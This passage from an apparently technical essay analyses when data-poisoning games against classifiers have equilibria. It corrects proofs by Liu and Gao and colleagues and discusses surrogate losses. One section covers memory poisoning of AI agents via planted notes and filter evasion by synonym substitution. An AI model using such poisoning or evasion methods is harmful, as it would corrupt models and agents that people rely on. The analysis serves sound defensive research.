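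The near-best responses to a = 0.1 are all the values from 0 up to, but not including, 0.3. No response attains 0.3, so V is a supremum (least upper bound), not a maximum.

At the best a, the guaranteed accuracy is 3(η/4)^(1/3), which approaches the unattainable value of 0 as η shrinks. Burtscheidt and colleagues report a general result of this kind for responses at most η above the minimum. But a large tolerance can make the attack worthless. In the example, once η exceeds 4/27 (about 0.15), the victim can reach an accuracy of 1 whatever the attacker does.

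Bergounioux and Haddou instead change the follower's objective, adding a small multiple of the square of the leader's payoff. The follower then breaks ties against the leader. If the attacker's payoff is the error rate 1 − θ and the multiple is 1/80, the victim minimises

a(θ − a)² + (1 − θ)²/80.

Each a now has a single best response. The attacker's best choice is again a = 0.1, and the victim's accuracy is 0.2. But Bergounioux and Haddou's proof requires both players' objectives to be convex in the follower's move, and they are not convex for neural networks.

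### Why an equilibrium exists for unlearnable examples

Liu and colleagues' theorem requires only that the set of weights be compact and that the losses be continuous in the input and the weights, so convexity is not needed. The attacker's set Γ is already compact, because the training set is finite and each coordinate of each input can shift by at most ε.

The proof first requires both payoffs to be continuous. The training loss is continuous because it is a finite average of continuous functions. The clean score is an average over a whole distribution, so its continuity requires a further condition, and bounded inputs, such as pixel values, are enough. For this step, Liu and colleagues adapt a lemma that Gao and colleagues used for evasion games.

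*The minimum training loss is continuous.* On a compact set, a continuous function is uniformly continuous. So for any c > 0, there is a distance δ such that moving the poison by less than δ changes the training loss of every model by at most c. The lowest of these losses then also changes by at most c. In their proof, Liu and colleagues choose δ separately for the best models at two poisons, although those models depend on the poisons being compared. Using one δ for all models closes this gap.

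*A near-best response stays near-best when the poison changes slightly.* Suppose that θ₀ is a near-best response to A, so that

J_c(A, θ₀) < m(A) + η.

If poisons A_k approach A, then J_c(A_k, θ₀) approaches J_c(A, θ₀) and m(A_k) approaches m(A). Because the inequality is strict for A, it also holds for A_k once k is large enough, so θ₀ is a near-best response to A_k. The near-best set is therefore lower semicontinuous, with θ₀ itself serving as the nearby response.

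*The guaranteed score cannot jump upward in the limit.* Let the guaranteed score V(A) be the least upper bound of the clean scores among the near-best responses to A. Since θ₀ is eventually a near-best response to A_k, V(A_k) is eventually at least s(θ₀). This is true of every near-best response to A, so the limit of the V(A_k), if they have one, is at least V(A). Liu and colleagues get this step from a general theorem that requires a lower semicontinuous score. The argument here holds θ₀ fixed, so it works for any bounded score, which helps when the score is accuracy.

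*A best poison exists.* Some sequence of poisons A_k in Γ has values V(A_k) that approach the infimum of V over Γ. Since Γ is compact, a subsequence converges to a poison A* in Γ. V is lower semicontinuous, so V(A*) is no higher than the infimum, and A* attains it.

Liu and colleagues complete the equilibrium by pairing A* with any near-best response θ*. The victim's actual score can therefore be well below V(A*). In the example, the pairs (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.29) are all equilibria, although the guaranteed accuracy is 0.3. There may also be several best poisons, all with the same guaranteed value.

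Burtscheidt and colleagues had used the same technique for their design problem in 2021. The argument also works for Lu and colleagues' injection game if the feasible set for new points is compact.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

#### Unbounded weights

Without a limit on the weights, the minimum training loss can jump. Suppose the victim fits a logistic regression, with a slope and an intercept, to just two points: a negative example at 0 and a positive example that the attacker can place at any p from −1 to 1. The clean data are as in the class-mean example, with positives to the right of 0 and negatives to the left. Let η be 0.1.

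If p is slightly below 0, a steep enough slope separates the two points, and the victim can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Every near-best model must classify both points correctly, so its threshold lies between p and 0 and it predicts "positive" on the left. Such a model is wrong about nearly all clean examples. The guaranteed accuracy is |p|/4, which shrinks towards 0 as p approaches 0.

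At p = 0 the two points coincide, so no model can tell them apart and the lowest possible loss jumps to log 2, about 0.69. A model that predicts "positive" on the right then fits as well as any other, so the guaranteed accuracy jumps to 1. The attacker has no best choice of p, because p should be as close to 0 as possible without reaching it and some other value is always closer.

Now suppose that neither the slope nor the intercept can exceed 10 in absolute value. Once p is within about 0.04 of 0, the victim can no longer separate the points well, and models with the correct orientation become nearly optimal again. The attacker therefore has no reason to move p closer to 0, and the theorem guarantees that a best p exists.

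Developers rarely set a hard limit on weights, but they often add a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty has a similar effect if the loss is never negative, because all near-best models then lie in a bounded region.

#### Zero tolerance

If η is zero, no response satisfies the strict inequality, because no model has a training loss below the minimum. Using exact best responses instead removes the slack that the proof needs to keep θ₀ near-best, and the a(θ − a)² game shows that an equilibrium may then not exist.

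Exact responses do not prevent an equilibrium from existing if each poison has only one exact response, as with regularised logistic regression, because there are no ties to break. Salas also gives an existence theorem for exact responses with ties, but it requires the follower's objective to be a fixed linear function. The theorem does not apply to poisoning because the attacker changes the victim's objective.

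#### A tolerance that includes its endpoint

Burtscheidt and colleagues warn that the guaranteed value can jump upward if near-best responses are defined as those at most η above the minimum. For example, let η = 0.1, and suppose the attacker picks a from 0 to 0.3. The victim can pick any model with an accuracy θ from 0 to 0.5, which has a training loss of |θ − a|, or one further model with an accuracy of 1, which has a training loss of 0.1 + a.

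The minimum training loss is always 0, at θ = a. If a model counts as near-best when its training loss is at most 0.1, the perfectly accurate model is near-best only at a = 0. The guaranteed accuracy is then 1 at a = 0 and a + 0.1 for every a above 0. The attacker can bring it as close to 0.1 as they like by lowering a toward 0, but can't reach 0.1, so they have no best move. If the loss must instead be less than 0.1, the perfectly accurate model is never near-best, and the attacker does best at a = 0, where the guaranteed accuracy is 0.1.

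Salas proves that including the endpoint is safe if the follower has a convex set of options and an objective that is strictly convex in its own move. A response exactly η above the minimum then has slightly better responses next to it, and these remain near-best when the leader moves a little. There is no such guarantee for neural-network training. Including the endpoint is useful for an optimistic attacker because it keeps the graph of near-best responses closed.

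#### Finite precision

On a computer, an equilibrium trivially exists. If each pixel value can change only by a whole number of steps, from −8 to 8, there are finitely many poisons, so one of them must have the lowest guaranteed accuracy. This holds for exact responses and either way of breaking ties.

The theorem still helps explain how the best poison depends on the precision. With exact responses in the a(θ − a)² game, the best move is 0.01 if a must be a multiple of 0.01, and 0.001 if a must be a multiple of 0.001. The best move is always one step away from a move that guarantees nothing. With a tolerance of 0.004, the best move is 0.1 at both precisions.

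### Victims who use adversarial training

A victim who suspects poisoning may use adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst small change of each training input. Liu and colleagues extended their theorem to two versions of it. In the version that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, the loss on an example is

L_adv(x, y; θ) = max L_ce(x + μ, y; θ),

where L_ce is the cross-entropy and the maximum is over all shifts μ with no coordinate larger than ε_d. This radius belongs to the victim and can differ from the attacker's ε.

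The other version, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy:

L_tra(x, y; θ) = L_ce(x, y; θ) + (1/λ) max KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + μ)).

Here f_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model assigns to x, and KL measures how much two such lists differ. The penalty is large if a small shift in the input can change the model's predictions a lot. A smaller λ gives the penalty more weight.

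The maximum over μ in adversarial training is part of the victim's loss, so it doesn't add another player to the game. The only new fact the proof needs is that both losses are continuous, which follows in the same way as the continuity of m(A). If a small change in the input or the weights has little effect on the loss at every μ, it has little effect on the largest of those losses.

The theorem guarantees that one of the allowed poisons is the strongest, but even the strongest may do no damage. If ε were zero, for example, the only allowed poison would be the unchanged data, and an equilibrium would still exist. The theorem therefore does not imply that a poisoning attack can degrade an adversarially trained model, although Liu and colleagues wrote that it does.

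The theorem also assumes that the victim finds the exact maximum over μ. Liu and colleagues approximated it with ten gradient steps in their experiments. The usual form of this method moves each coordinate according to the sign of its gradient. Because that sign can flip abruptly, the loss that the victim actually minimises need not be continuous.

### A defender who minimises

When the defender leads, the same question arises about the best defence. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies AI agents that store notes in a memory and retrieve the k notes most similar to each new query. An attacker plants up to n notes, hoping the agent will retrieve them for certain queries. The poison affects what the agent reads, not its training.

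The defender moves first by committing to a filter. The filter scores each new note by its similarity to past queries and rejects it if the score is above μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of harmless notes. The defender chooses κ from an interval [κ_min, κ_max] to minimise

S(κ) + λ·FPR(κ).

S(κ) is the largest share of the targeted queries for which the attacker can get a planted note past the filter and into the agent's results. FPR(κ) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless notes that the filter rejects, and λ is the weight the defender gives to this rate.

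In Proposition 20, Gowda states that this game has an equilibrium. Gowda argues that the defender's objective is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it cannot jump downward at a limit point, and concludes that it has a minimum on the interval. But upper semicontinuity guarantees a maximum, not a minimum. For example, in the a(θ − a)² game with exact responses, the guaranteed accuracy is upper semicontinuous on a compact interval but has no minimum.

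The proof also leaves out the false-positive term. Without that term, the conclusion is true for a simpler reason. S(κ) is a share of a finite number of queries, so it takes only finitely many values and must have a minimum. The defender can reach this minimum by choosing κ_min, since a stricter filter never helps the attacker.

With the false-positive term, the minimum may not exist. Suppose κ ranges from 1 to 3, and the attacker succeeds on no queries if κ is below 2 and on all of them otherwise. Let λ·FPR(κ) fall linearly from 0.2 at κ = 1 to 0 at κ = 3. The defender's total loss then falls towards 0.1 as κ rises towards 2, jumps to 1.1 at κ = 2, and falls to 1 at κ = 3. The defender can get as close to 0.1 as it likes but cannot reach it.

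The problem goes away if Gowda's filter rejects notes whose score exactly equals the threshold, instead of accepting them. A planted note would then need a score strictly below the threshold to get through, so it would also get through a slightly stricter filter. S(κ) could no longer jump upward at a limit point, and a minimum would exist whenever the false-positive rate is continuous. In the example, the defender would choose κ = 2 and lose 0.1. The strict inequality serves the same purpose in Liu and colleagues' definition of a near-best response.

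No change is needed if the defender measures false positives on a finite sample of notes, because the total loss can then take only finitely many values.

Gowda also reports that a combination of defences reduced the success of three known attacks to zero, and calls this the defender's ideal equilibrium. But an equilibrium would require the defences to hold against the attacker's best response, not just against three fixed attacks. In the same paper, Gowda found that attackers could evade detection by replacing words with synonyms, with almost no loss of success.

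## Is the equilibrium poison the strongest one achievable?

The existence theorem shows that an attacker who plans for the victim's most accurate near-best response has a best poison. Liu and colleagues claim more in their abstract. For certain loss functions, which the abstract does not name, they call the equilibrium the most powerful attack because it leaves the victim with the lowest test accuracy "among all networks" in its hypothesis class.

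In the body of the paper, Remark 9 uses the margin loss and adds the condition that the victim trains on the poisoned data. Liu and colleagues write that they can prove the claim in the same way as an earlier result on evasion. In the appendix, they return to the remark but replace the margin loss with a loss that counts errors. They end with Corollary 17, which establishes only that the game has an equilibrium. It doesn't compare the equilibrium poison with other poisons, or the victim with other networks.

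The phrase "among all networks" probably comes from the earlier result by Gao and colleagues. In their game the classifier leads, and they state that the equilibrium network has the highest adversarial accuracy of all networks with the same structure. Adversarial accuracy is the share of examples that a network labels correctly under every shift the attacker may make. Comparing networks makes sense there because the leader chooses a network, but in poisoning the leader chooses a data set, so the natural comparison is between data sets.

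The evasion result also has a flaw. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes without justification that the equilibrium network, which has the lowest average worst-case margin loss, also makes the fewest errors. Suppose 60% of examples are positives at 0.5, 40% are negatives at −0.5, and the attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1. The classifier predicts "positive" when wx + b > 0, with w and b between −1 and 1. For w ≥ 0 the average worst-case margin loss is −0.4w − 0.2b, and negative values of w do worse, so the equilibrium is w = b = 1. That classifier labels every input positive, so its adversarial accuracy is 60%, while w = 1 and b = 0 would give 100%. An attacker or defender who cares about accuracy therefore needs a payoff that counts errors.

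### Accuracy as the attacker's payoff

The loss in Corollary 17 is

L_acc = −1 if the margin loss is negative, and 0 otherwise.

If a model labels 30 of 100 clean examples correctly, its average L_acc is −0.3. The attacker minimises the negative of this average, which is the model's clean accuracy, 0.3. The victim still trains with cross-entropy.

Accuracy jumps whenever a prediction changes, so the existence theorem does not apply to it directly. But accuracy is lower semicontinuous if ties count as errors, which means that when models converge to a model θ, their accuracy in the limit can be higher than θ's but not lower. If θ labels an example correctly, the margin loss on that example is strictly below zero, and it stays below zero for every model close enough to θ. Models that converge to θ therefore eventually label the example correctly too. Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits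 of averages, extends this from single examples to a whole distribution.

This is enough for Liu and colleagues' existence proof, which uses a general theorem that requires only that the score be lower semicontinuous. Salas presents that theorem as the first form of Berge's maximum theorem.

If ties counted as correct, accuracy could jump upward at a limit point and this theorem would not apply. For example, suppose half of the clean examples are positives at exactly 0 and the other half are negatives spread evenly between 0 and 1. The victim chooses a threshold t from 0 to 1 and labels an input positive if it lies above t. For any t above 0, the positives are all wrong and the negatives below t are right, so accuracy is t/2. At t = 0, the negatives are all wrong and the positives lie exactly on the threshold, so accuracy is 0 if ties count as errors and 50% if they count as correct.

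Suppose the attacker chooses a number a from 0 to 1, and the victim chooses a threshold t with training loss (t − a)². The only exact best response is t = a, while the responses within a tolerance of 0.01 are the thresholds less than 0.1 from a.

| Responses the attacker plans for | Ties count as errors | Ties count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | a = 0 gives 0% | No best move |
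| Responses within 0.01 | a = 0 guarantees 5% | a = 0.1 guarantees 10% |

With exact responses and ties counted as correct, the attacker wants a to be as small as possible without being 0, and there is no such number. With near-best responses, a best move exists under both conventions. At a = 0.1, the threshold 0 is just outside the near-best set because the set is defined by a strict inequality.

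Corollary 17 therefore holds even without its convention of counting ties as errors, because the argument that tracks one fixed near-best response as the poison changes works for any bounded score. The convention makes Liu and colleagues' own proof work, and it also preserves the existence of an equilibrium when each poison has a single exact response.

Counting ties as errors is the more sensible convention, because counting them as correct would give 100% accuracy to a network whose weights are all zero, which scores every class the same. On a real test set, the choice doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists, because a finite set of images allows only finitely many accuracies, and one of them must be the lowest that a poison can guarantee.

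### The victim is not the worst network in its class

Read literally, the abstract claims that no network in the hypothesis class has lower test accuracy than the equilibrium victim. This is false. If ε is zero, the only allowed poison is the clean data, so the equilibrium victim is an ordinary well-trained network, and other networks in the class have lower test accuracy.

It can also fail when the attacker has real power. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had 92.36% accuracy. If each of its ten output scores is moved along by one place, so that the score for "aeroplane" becomes the score for "automobile" and so on, only the order of the last layer's weights changes, and the new network belongs to the same model class. It mislabels every image that the old network labelled correctly, so its accuracy is at most 7.64%, compared with 13.25% for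 the victim of their computed poison.

Ordinary training would not produce the reordered network, because its training loss is very high. Remark 9 excludes such networks by requiring the victim to train on the poisoned set. But even among models that fit the poisoned data well, the victim need not be the worst, because an equilibrium can pair A* with any near-best response, including the most accurate.

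### No other poison has a lower guaranteed accuracy

The claim becomes true if it compares poisons by their guaranteed accuracy:

V(A*) ≤ V(A) for every A in Γ.

An equilibrium poison is defined as one that minimises V, so calling A* the most powerful poison in this sense restates the definition. Corollary 17 proves only that the minimum exists.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, set a similar goal for people who want to protect their data. They define the "true learnability" of a perturbed data set as the highest clean accuracy that a model trained on it could reach. The best perturbation minimizes this accuracy.

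Their definition has no tolerance η and allows an arbitrary learning algorithm. Taken literally, it can't rank poisons, because an algorithm could ignore the data and always return the same accurate network, which would make the highest accuracy the same for every poison. V(A) avoids this by counting only models that fit the poisoned data almost as well as possible. Wang and colleagues consider the exact quantity intractable and work with a restricted set of parameters around a model trained by the data owner.

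They also object to the usual way of evaluating a poison, which is to train a few models on it and report their test accuracy, because this doesn't give an upper bound on the accuracy another training run might achieve. In one experiment, they took a ResNet-18 that had been trained on images with error-minimising perturbations and had about 10% accuracy. Fine-tuning it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, while allowing only a small total change in the weights, raised its accuracy to nearly 80%.

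This shows that a very accurate model can have weights close to those of a very inaccurate one, so the accuracy of one trained model is weak evidence about V. It does not show that V was 80% for that poison, because the fine-tuned victim had clean images, which the victim in the game lacks, and a small change in the weights can still raise the training loss by more than η.

### Another poison may do more damage to the trained victim

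A developer ends up with one model, not a set of near-best responses. The equilibrium does not guarantee that no other allowed poison would have left this developer with a less accurate model, though that guarantee matters most in practice.

Suppose the attacker has only two poisons, and each has two near-best responses with the following clean accuracies.

| | Less accurate response | More accurate response | Guaranteed accuracy V |
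|---|---|---|---|
| Poison 1 | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Poison 2 | 30% | 35% | 35% |

A pessimistic attacker compares 60% with 35% and picks poison 2, while an optimistic attacker compares 5% with 30% and picks poison 1. Each choice is an equilibrium under that attacker's convention.

Which poison does more damage depends on the model that training finds. If training on poison 1 finds the 5% model, the pessimistic attacker has chosen the weaker attack by at least 25 points. If it finds the 60% model, poison 2 is stronger by at least 25 points. When training is equally likely to find either of the victim's possible models on each poison, both poisons leave an average accuracy of 32.5%. Poison 1 becomes the stronger attack on average if training on it is even slightly more likely to find the 5% model, though the attacker can still guarantee only that accuracy won't exceed 60%.

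Real networks can have equally large gaps between models that fit the same data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained ResNet-18s on clean CIFAR-10 images with plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Networks that started from random weights reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy. Networks that first learned randomly labelled copies of the images and then trained on the correct labels also reached 100% training accuracy, but only 56.0% test accuracy.

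Few developers would pretrain on random labels, and the test accuracy of the randomly started networks varied by only about 0.2 points over five runs. Ordinary training can therefore consistently produce models from one part of a widely varied set. V(A) depends only on the most accurate models in that set, regardless of which ones training usually produces. These networks trained on unpoisoned data, so the experiment does not measure the gap for any particular poison.

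The width of the gap limits how wrong the pessimistic attacker can be. Suppose that the near-best responses to a rival poison A differ in accuracy by at most d, and that the victim's trained model would be a near-best response to whichever poison it received. Then

accuracy after A* ≤ V(A*) ≤ V(A) ≤ accuracy after A + d.

The rival can therefore beat the equilibrium poison by at most d. For poison 1 in the table, d is 55 points, so the bound is too loose to be useful. If every poison has exactly one response, d is zero and the equilibrium poison is the strongest against the actual victim. This holds in the class-mean example, where no position for the two added points does more damage than −5.

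In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Huang and colleagues' error-minimising images reduced accuracy more than the poison from Liu and colleagues' own equilibrium-seeking algorithm. The ResNet-18 trained on the algorithm's poison had 13.25% accuracy, and one trained on the error-minimising images had 10.16%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 8.35% and 1.90%. These results do not contradict V(A*) ≤ V(A), because they are accuracies of individual trained models and the algorithm only approximates an equilibrium, with a payoff other than accuracy. But they are a reason not to assume that an equilibrium poison gives the lowest measured accuracy.

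### What "strongest" is relative to

Even the true inequality compares A* only with the other poisons in Γ, and only for one specification of the victim and the payoff. Changing any of the following can change which poison is strongest.

A larger budget (ε or q) adds poisons to Γ, so the lowest guaranteed accuracy can fall but not rise. In the class-mean example, two points can do more damage than one.

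In the theorem, the attacker can choose a separate shift for every training example, but in Liu and colleagues' algorithm a neural network generates the shifts. This generator takes the image as input but not its label, and its last layer keeps each pixel's shift within ε. The algorithm therefore searches only the poisons that such a generator can produce, and a stronger one may lie outside that set.

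Costa and colleagues restrict the attacker differently, by fixing the labels of the injected points in advance. Their optimum is the strongest poison for those labels. The order of the q injected points does not matter, so with two classes, an attacker who also wanted the best labels would have to solve q + 1 problems, one for each possible number of positive labels.

The theorem's payoff is an average over the whole clean distribution D, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm and Costa and colleagues' attacker both use the clean training set instead.

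The two measures can rank models differently, since a network may memorise its training images. The ResNet-18s with 84.8% and 56.0% test accuracy both labelled every training image correctly, so an attacker who counted errors on that set would consider them equally accurate. A poison that is optimal on the training set may therefore not be optimal on new images, even if the attacker solves the optimisation problem perfectly.

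The near-best responses depend on the victim's hypothesis class and training loss, and the model that training finds can also depend on the starting weights. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on victims that started from a pretrained network. The victim's accuracy fell to 28% when the attacker had built the poison with the victim's exact pretrained weights, but victims that started from other pretrained weights reached 45% or more on the same kind of poison. An attacker will rarely know these weights, so a drop to 28% is unlikely outside the experiment.

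An attacker who is unsure about the victim can plan for several possible victims and score each poison by the highest V among them. Adding victims can only raise that score, so the attacker can guarantee damage against more victims, but less against each.

### A larger tolerance weakens the guarantee

The tolerance η involves the same trade-off. Write V_η(A) for the guaranteed accuracy at tolerance η. If η′ is larger than η, every model within η of the minimum training loss is also within η′ of it. The near-best set can gain models but not lose any, so its highest accuracy cannot fall:

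V_η(A) ≤ V_η′(A) for every poison A.

The minimum of V over all poisons therefore also does not increase when the tolerance shrinks. If A′ is the best poison at the larger tolerance η′, the best poison at the smaller tolerance η guarantees at most V_η(A′), which is at most V_η′(A′).

The best poison can also change. The next example keeps the two poisons above and adds a third model, with 90% accuracy, to the victim's options under each. The table gives hypothetical training losses above the minimum.

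| | Model's accuracy (training loss above the minimum) |
|---|---|
| Poison 1 | 5% (0), 60% (0.05), 90% (0.30) |
| Poison 2 | 30% (0), 35% (0.02), 90% (0.20) |

The guaranteed accuracies follow from which models fall within the tolerance.

| Tolerance η | V for poison 1 | V for poison 2 | Better poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 30% | 1 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 35% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 90% | 1 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | Tie |

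The best guarantee weakens from 5% to 35%, then to 60% and 90%, while the better choice switches from poison 1 to poison 2 and back. At a tolerance of 0.5, the victim may choose any of the models, and neither poison guarantees more damage than the best of these models already suffers.

This is the general pattern at very large tolerances. In *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019), which studies leaders who guard against imperfect followers, every feasible choice by the follower counts as near-optimal when the tolerance is infinite. For a poisoning attacker, V(A) would then be the accuracy of the best model in the hypothesis class, whatever the poison.

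A smaller tolerance η gives a stronger guarantee but covers fewer victims. If training typically stops 0.05 above the minimum loss, a guarantee for η = 0.01 does not apply to the resulting models. The existence theorem holds for every positive η, so the attacker cannot use it to choose one and must instead estimate how close real training gets to the minimum.

### The statement that holds

Suppose that Γ and Θ are compact, the victim's training loss is continuous in the poison and the weights, η is above zero, and the attacker's payoff is clean accuracy on D. Then some poison A* minimizes V over Γ. Every near-best response to A*, meaning every model in Θ whose training loss on A* is less than η above the minimum, has a clean accuracy of at most V(A*). No other poison in Γ keeps all of its near-best responses at or below a lower accuracy.

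## How does the choice of loss function change which poison wins?

A pessimistic attacker has a best poison when the payoff is clean accuracy, but the algorithms that search for poisons optimise something else. Lu and colleagues maximise cross-entropy, and Liu and colleagues maximise a loss of their own design. Accuracy is impractical to optimise with gradients because tiny changes in the weights usually flip no predictions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Similarly, Gao and colleagues proved that on a finite data set, if no worst-case score is an exact tie, all networks with nearly the same weights have the same accuracy under attack.

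A smooth loss used in place of accuracy is called a surrogate loss. If the surrogate ranks models differently from accuracy, an attacker can solve the optimisation problem perfectly and still pick the weaker poison.

### One large mistake can outweigh many small ones

Suppose an attacker has two poisons, one that produces model P and one that produces model Q. The table gives each model's margin loss on ten test points. With two classes, a margin loss of m corresponds to a cross-entropy of log(1 + e^m).

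| Model | Margin losses | Average margin loss | Average cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 once, −0.1 nine times | 0.91 | 1.58 | 90% |
| Q | 0.1 ten times | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0% |

An attacker who maximises either average chooses the poison that leads to P, which makes one mistake, even though the other poison would have made the victim wrong every time.

Margin loss can also be the same for a strong poison and a harmless one. In the class-mean example, let the model's score for "positive" over "negative" be x − t, where t is the threshold. Moving the threshold left raises every point's score by the same amount, which lowers the loss on each positive and raises the loss on each negative by that amount. The two classes are equally common, so the average margin loss is −1 for every t. An attacker with this payoff is indifferent between placing the two points at 1, which leaves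 accuracy at 100%, and placing them at −5, which lowers it to 87.5%. Average cross-entropy grows as t moves away from 0 in either direction, so an attacker who maximises it chooses −5.

A high cross-entropy still implies some errors if the model's scores have a limit. With two classes, a correctly labelled example has a cross-entropy below log 2. If no margin loss exceeds M, an average cross-entropy of L therefore implies an error rate of at least

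(L − log 2) / (log(1 + e^M) − log 2).

For model P, where M is 10, this gives 9.5%, close to the true 10%. If margin losses could reach 100, the same average loss would only guarantee an error rate of at least 0.9%.

The attacker could instead use a payoff that levels off in both directions, such as 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)) with a small T. With T = 0.05, model P scores 0.21 and model Q scores 0.88, so the attacker chooses correctly. But the gradient is then tiny for every example that isn't close to a tie. The slope is 2.1 at a margin loss of −0.1 and about 0.00000004 at −1. Payoffs that more closely approximate an error count are therefore less useful to a gradient method that starts from an accurate model.

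### The proof behind Remark 9

Remark 9 relies on Gao and colleagues' Theorem 4.4, the flawed claim that the equilibrium classifier under margin loss has the highest adversarial accuracy in its class. The error is in the last line of the proof of Lemma 4.3. According to the lemma, every equilibrium of the margin-loss game is also an equilibrium of a second game whose payoff counts errors. The proof begins with a correct step: if any allowed shift makes the network mislabel an input, then the shift with the highest margin loss does so too. An attacker who maximises margin loss therefore causes as many errors in a given network as one who maximises the number of errors.

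The last line then assumes that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors. The two measures agree on a single input, because a higher margin loss never turns a mistake into a correct prediction, but their averages over many inputs can disagree, as models P and Q show.

The earlier counterexample to this theorem had inputs at −0.5, while Gao and colleagues assume inputs between 0 and 1. The theorem also fails within that range. Suppose that 80% of examples are positives at x = 0.5 and 20% are negatives at x = 0. The classifier predicts "positive" if wx + b > 0, with w and b between −1 and 1. A linear network with two outputs and parameters between −0.5 and 0.5 has exactly these score differences. Without an attack, the average margin loss is

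−0.8(0.5w + b) + 0.2b = −0.4w − 0.6b,

which is lowest at w = b = 1. An attack of radius 0.1 adds 0.1|w| to this, and the minimum stays in the same place.

| Classifier | Average margin loss, no attack | Average margin loss, radius 0.1 | Accuracy in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, b = 1 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 80% |
| w = 1, b = −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 | 100% |

Raising b improves the margin of four positives for every negative whose margin it worsens. The average margin therefore keeps improving even after the negatives are misclassified.

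Cross-entropy leads to the same mistake here. With no attack, its minimum is at w = 1 and b ≈ 0.998, which also gives 80% accuracy. But if w and b can range from −10 to 10, cross-entropy is lowest at w = 10 and b ≈ −1.75, which gives 100% accuracy. Margin loss is lowest at w = b = 10, and its accuracy stays at 80% however far the limits expand. This is because making a confident, correct prediction more confident barely lowers cross-entropy, but lowers margin loss as much as correcting a mistake does.

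The example contradicts the theorem itself, so a better proof cannot fix it, and the theorem needs a further assumption. One sufficient assumption is that a single network has the lowest worst-case margin loss on every example at once.

Changing the payoff to count errors does not fully solve the problem either, because a most accurate network may not exist. Suppose half of the examples are positives at exactly 1 and the rest are negatives spread evenly between 0 and 1. With no attack, accuracy approaches 100% as the threshold rises towards 1. When the threshold reaches 1, the positives become ties, which count as errors, and accuracy drops to 50%. Counting ties as errors, which helped an attacker who minimises accuracy, works against a classifier that leads and maximises it. This problem does not arise on a finite data set, where accuracy can take only finitely many values.

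Gao and colleagues also use Theorem 4.4 to prove part of a later result, which states that adding ordinary clean loss to the training objective cannot raise adversarial accuracy. That part needs a new proof. The paper later appeared in *Acta Mathematica Scientia*, and *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* (Gao et al., 2023) repeated the claim about margin loss without adding a condition. There seems to be no published correction.

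Corollary 17, Liu and colleagues' existence result for accuracy, does not depend on the theorem. Its payoff is accuracy, so the proof does not have to translate average margins into numbers of errors.

### A surrogate with an upper bound

For their experiments, Liu and colleagues wanted a payoff with a maximum. Cross-entropy can grow without limit, so the attacker's algorithm has no natural stopping point. In their existence theorem, cross-entropy is bounded above because bounded weights and inputs produce bounded scores, but the algorithm does not enforce a bound on the weights.

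Their replacement is

L_sur(x, y; θ) = −max L_ce(x, k; θ), with the maximum over all wrong classes k.

L_sur is the logarithm of the smallest probability that the model assigns to any wrong class. An attacker who maximises it tries to make every wrong class likely. Liu and colleagues observe that maximising cross-entropy only lowers the probability of the true class, while maximising L_sur also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes.

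The bound follows from a short calculation. Let p_y be the probability of the true class. The K − 1 wrong classes share the remaining 1 − p_y, so the smallest of them has at most (1 − p_y)/(K − 1). Therefore

L_sur ≤ log((1 − p_y)/(K − 1)) ≤ −log(K − 1).

With ten classes the maximum is −log 9, about −2.20. The model reaches it when the true class has probability 0 and every wrong class has probability 1/9. Solving the first inequality for p_y gives the link to cross-entropy:

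L_ce ≥ −log(1 − (K − 1)e^(L_sur)).

As L_sur approaches its maximum, the right-hand side goes to infinity, and cross-entropy must do so too.

#### What happened with cross-entropy

Liu and colleagues ran their algorithm with each payoff and recorded the gradient with respect to the simulated victim's weights. With cross-entropy, the gradient was about a hundred times larger than with L_sur, and it diverged. Even after they capped the gradient's norm at 10, a common remedy, the victim's training loss on the poisoned data did not converge with cross-entropy, whereas it did with L_sur.

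The explosion probably comes from growing weights. Gao and colleagues showed that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's output scores has norm at most √2, so the large values must arise in the step from weights to scores. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can always increase it by making wrong scores larger, which favours larger weights.

This experiment supports using the surrogate to stabilise the algorithm. It does not show whether the surrogate produces a stronger poison, because Liu and colleagues compared gradients and training losses, not the test accuracy of victims trained on the two poisons.

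#### Why the two losses are not equivalent

Liu and colleagues call L_sur "equivalent" to cross-entropy for solving the game, but their inequality shows only that a high L_sur guarantees a high cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can be high when L_sur is not. The table compares three predictions over ten classes. The attacker prefers higher values in every column.

| Probabilities | Result | Margin loss | Cross-entropy | L_sur |
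|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class 0.19, each other class 0.09 | Correct | −0.75 | 1.66 | −2.41 |
| True class 0.45, one wrong class 0.50, others share 0.05 equally | Wrong | 0.11 | 0.80 | −5.08 |
| One wrong class 0.99, all others share 0.01 equally | Wrong | 6.79 | 6.80 | −6.80 |

An attacker who uses L_sur prefers the correct prediction most and the confident mistake least. An attacker who uses cross-entropy prefers the confident mistake most, but still prefers the correct prediction to the narrow mistake. Margin loss is the only one of the three that makes the attacker prefer both mistakes to the correct prediction.

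The surrogate's preference comes from the way it treats the wrong classes. We can write it as

L_sur = log((1 − p_y)/(K − 1)) − log(average wrong-class probability / smallest wrong-class probability).

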